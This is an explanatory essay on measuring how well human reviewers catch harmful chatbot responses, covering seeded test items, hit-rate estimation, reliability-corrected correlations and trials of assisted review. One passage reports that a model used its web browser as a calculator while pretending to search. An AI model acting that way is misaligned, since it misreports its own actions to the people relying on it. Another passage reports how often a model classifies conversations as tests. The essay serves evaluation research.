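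### Why rare harm makes hidden test items necessary

Fake threats are an example of seeded items, which are test items with known answers placed unannounced among a person's real work. Without them, measuring a hit rate can take a lot of reviewing. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer has to go through about 200,000 responses to see 200 harmful ones, which takes 200 working days at 1,000 a day. Someone also has to check the responses the reviewer let through. A sample of 200 harmful responses is enough to measure an 80% hit rate to within about six points.

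Some kinds of harm are rarer still. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's automated graders checked a sample of ChatGPT responses after the release of GPT-5.4. The graders found prohibited sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 responses and prohibited self-harm content in about four. Finding 200 harmful responses would take about 180,000 responses for sexual content and more than five million for self-harm.

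Seeding is much faster, but it also makes harmful responses more common. The table shows the trade-off for a reviewer who handles 1,000 responses a day, including seeded ones.

| Seeded harmful responses per day | Working days to reach 200 | Total share harmful if the real rate is 2% | Total share harmful if the real rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 40 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
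| 20 | 10 | 4.0% | 2.1% |

In our running example, where 2% of responses are harmful, five seeded items a day barely change the reviewer's job. If the real rate is 0.1%, the same five items make harmful responses six times as common in the reviewer's queue.

### A study of people who review chatbot responses

Suppose the company employs 100 reviewers and wants to know whether a laboratory test predicts their performance at work. Each reviewer first takes a conventional test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses. They then each spend 40 working days on their normal queue, under the usual quota and policy, with five seeded harmful responses a day, for a total of 200. If reviewers differ from one another about as much as the airport's screeners did, the work scores will have a reliability of about 0.82.

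The seeded responses should come from real conversations. To produce them for a model that isn't yet public, Williams and colleagues take a real conversation, remove the old model's last response and have the new model write another. They did this to forecast the new model's behaviour, not to test people, but their results suggest that sampling real situations is worth the effort. In 13 cases, a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The method had predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

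But their forecasts were sometimes far off. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but it did so in 35. They could measure the error because they had fixed the forecast before looking at the outcome. The company should likewise write down each reviewer's predicted hit rate before it sees the work results.

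Reviewers in the study should be able to escalate a doubtful response, as they can at work. If a reviewer flags 60% of the harmful responses and escalates another 20%, the hit rate is 60% or 80%, depending on whether escalations count. The fairest rule is to count an escalation as a hit only if the colleague who receives it acts in time. The company should also report how many harmless responses each reviewer escalates, since a reviewer could avoid misses by escalating everything.

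Some responses will have no agreed label. The company could keep them in the test and have three senior colleagues label each one without seeing the reviewer's decision. If the colleagues disagree, the response could stay unscored until the people who write the policy rule on it. If the ruling changes the policy, it shouldn't count against a reviewer who followed the old version. The company should report results for these ambiguous responses separately, because a reviewer may be excellent on clear violations but no better than chance on ambiguous responses.

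### Checking the real misses

The company also needs an equivalent of the covert tests, to find out whether reviewers catch real harmful responses as often as seeded ones. It could reread a random sample of what they let through, but most of that effort would go on harmless text. For a similar problem with rare model failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the cases most likely to be bad and then correcting for the oversampling.

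Over 20 days, the reviewer in our example would see about 20,000 responses, correctly flag 320 harmful ones and let 17,720 through. Suppose a classifier picks out the 1,000 most suspicious of those let through, and auditors reread them all and find 60 harmful ones. The auditors also reread a random 1,000 of the other 16,720 and find one harmful response, which suggests there are about 17 among the 16,720. The estimated number of misses is therefore 77, and the estimated hit rate is 320 / 397, or 81%.

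The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on that single find. The true number of misses could plausibly be from 60 to about 150, which puts the hit rate between 68% and 84%. Pooling the results of all 100 reviewers would greatly narrow this range. If the pooled hit rate were 65% for real harmful responses and 80% for seeded ones, the company would know that its seeded items were too easy.

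### Comparing the scores

The company can now compare the two sets of scores in each of the three senses of "predict". To check whether the test predicts the level of performance, it compares average hit rates and false alarm rates in the test with those at work. Unlike the airport, it can count false alarms, because a senior colleague checks every flag.

For the ranking, the company calculates the correlation between the reviewers' test and work scores. As with the mammogram readers, luck in either score lowers it:

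observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of work score)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.82, the company should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.38. With only 50 harmful items in each setting, it would expect 0.27 and might wrongly conclude that the test was poor. Even with the longer tests, 100 reviewers are too few for a precise estimate, because an observed correlation of 0.38 would be compatible with values from about 0.20 to 0.54.

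To find out whether the test predicts the effect of a change, the company has to make the same change in both settings. It could randomly give some reviewers the interface that highlights suspicious sentences, first in the test and then at work, and compare the gain in the test with the gain at work.

### When an effect changes with use

A gain measured in the first week may change if reviewers learn when to trust the highlights, or if they stop reading anything that isn't highlighted. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes like these. They propose measuring four effects, which can be illustrated with invented hit rates from week eight of a trial.

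| Reviewers' use of the highlights | Hit rate in week eight |
|---|---|
| Never had them | 80% |
| Got them for the first time this week | 88% |
| Have had them since week one | 83% |
| Had them until this week | 76% |

The immediate effect is the gain for first-time users, 88 − 80, or eight points. The habituation effect is the change from repeated use, 83 − 88, or minus five points. They add up to the global effect of three points, which is what the company would gain by giving everyone the highlights from the start. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the highlights and people who never had them. Here it is minus four points, which suggests that reviewers have become worse at working alone.

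To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some people to have the assistance throughout and some never to have it. Others would start using it at different times, and a further group would stop at different times. Wang and Baiocchi call this a stepped double wedge design.

A common alternative is to switch the assistance on or off at random for each decision. This can mislead, because everybody then gets only part of the exposure they would have in normal use. Wang and Baiocchi work through a case in which people grow more likely to agree with an algorithm the more they use it. In a long trial, the error in the estimated effect on accuracy approaches

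−(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*b*

where *p* is the share of decisions with assistance, *a* is how often the algorithm is right, and *b* is how much full exposure raises the chance of agreeing with it. If *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the trial understates the gain in accuracy by eight points. The error is in this direction because, as in the alien experiment, agreeing more often with an algorithm that is usually right raises overall accuracy.

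Few employers have enough reviewers for the stepped design. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of this case, when exposure had a strong effect (*b* = 0.2), the stepped design needed at least about 175 people to estimate the average global effect more accurately than the simpler trial. When the effect was half as strong, it needed more than 800. A smaller company might do better to give half its reviewers the highlights throughout and compare the two groups each week. This would show whether the overall benefit was shrinking, but not whether habituation was the cause.

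The framework also assumes that the algorithm recommends one decision and doesn't change during the trial. It could fit a tool that marks each response as suspicious or not, if the company doesn't update the tool partway through. Wang and Baiocchi say that many language models don't fit the framework, because they produce long text and can adapt to their users. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that people don't influence one another. Reviewers who discuss the highlights with each other would break that assumption, so the company might have to assign whole teams rather than individuals.

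### Can people recognise the test items?

Seeded items are not a fair test if reviewers can tell them from real work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing fake threats. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag. Much of the problem therefore comes from where the software places the fake threats, which can be fixed.

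Reviewers might recognize a seeded chatbot response by an old date, a previous model's style or a conversation they have seen before. Building the test from real conversations makes it harder to recognize, at least for AI models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of regenerated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of ordinary test material. Human reviewers may notice different clues, so the company should ask a separate group of reviewers to guess which responses are seeded. It could also seed harmless responses from the same sources, so that an unusual style isn't a reliable sign of harm.

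### Seeding changes what reviewers look for

Even test items that reviewers can't tell from real ones can change performance by making harm seem more common, which weakens the prevalence effect (the tendency to miss targets when they are rare). In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared on only 10% of the ordinary screens. When the researchers added screens that all contained a T and gave feedback on them, students also found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. A later experiment suggested that the improvement came mainly from the extra targets, not the feedback.

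In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When the extra screens all contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A company that seeds only instructions for building weapons might therefore see its reviewers' scores improve while they still miss just as many replies that encourage self-harm.

Feedback could still matter in other kinds of work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that people who drew boxes around objects in images did better work when they regularly got feedback on items with known answers. Similar feedback might help the company's reviewers, but the study would then not measure how well they review without help. The company should therefore hold back feedback on seeded items until the end of the study.

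The company could also measure how much seeding affects the results by randomly giving some reviewers two seeded items a day and others 20. If both groups catch the same share, seeding probably has little influence. If the second group catches more, the first group's hit rate is the better forecast for an unseeded queue, though probably still too high. This matters less for an employer that seeds permanently, as airports do, because the seeded items are then part of the job that the test has to predict.

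### Harms that nobody thought to seed

A company can seed only the kinds of failure it already knows about. OpenAI's method of regenerating real conversations could uncover some new ones before a model's release, but OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Airports partly overcome the limits of seeding known threats by running covert tests, in which an auditor can try a hiding place that isn't in the software. The company could ask people outside the review team to invent new kinds of harmful response and seed a few each month. There would be too few results to rank reviewers, but they could reveal a type of harm that almost everyone misses.

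### Realism at the expense of control

In a real queue, every reviewer sees different responses on different days, so an unusually hard week can look like a drop in skill. Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues describe the general dilemma in *Visual search at the airport*: researchers struggle to reproduce real conditions in the laboratory and to keep the laboratory's precision and control in the field. Randomly assigning the seeded items solves part of the problem, because no reviewer will systematically get the harder ones, but it can't show which feature of the job makes a reviewer miss more at work than in the test.

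In the laboratory half of the study, the company could give some reviewers the test without time pressure and others the same test at the pace of the real queue. It could also give some reviewers a detailed policy and others a vague one. If scores from the hurried test were much closer to performance at work, time pressure would be a likely reason for the gap, and future tests should include it. If the vague policy made no difference, the company could leave it out. Hammond similarly recommends that researchers, when sampling situations, specify the variables that would critically change the result if ignored.
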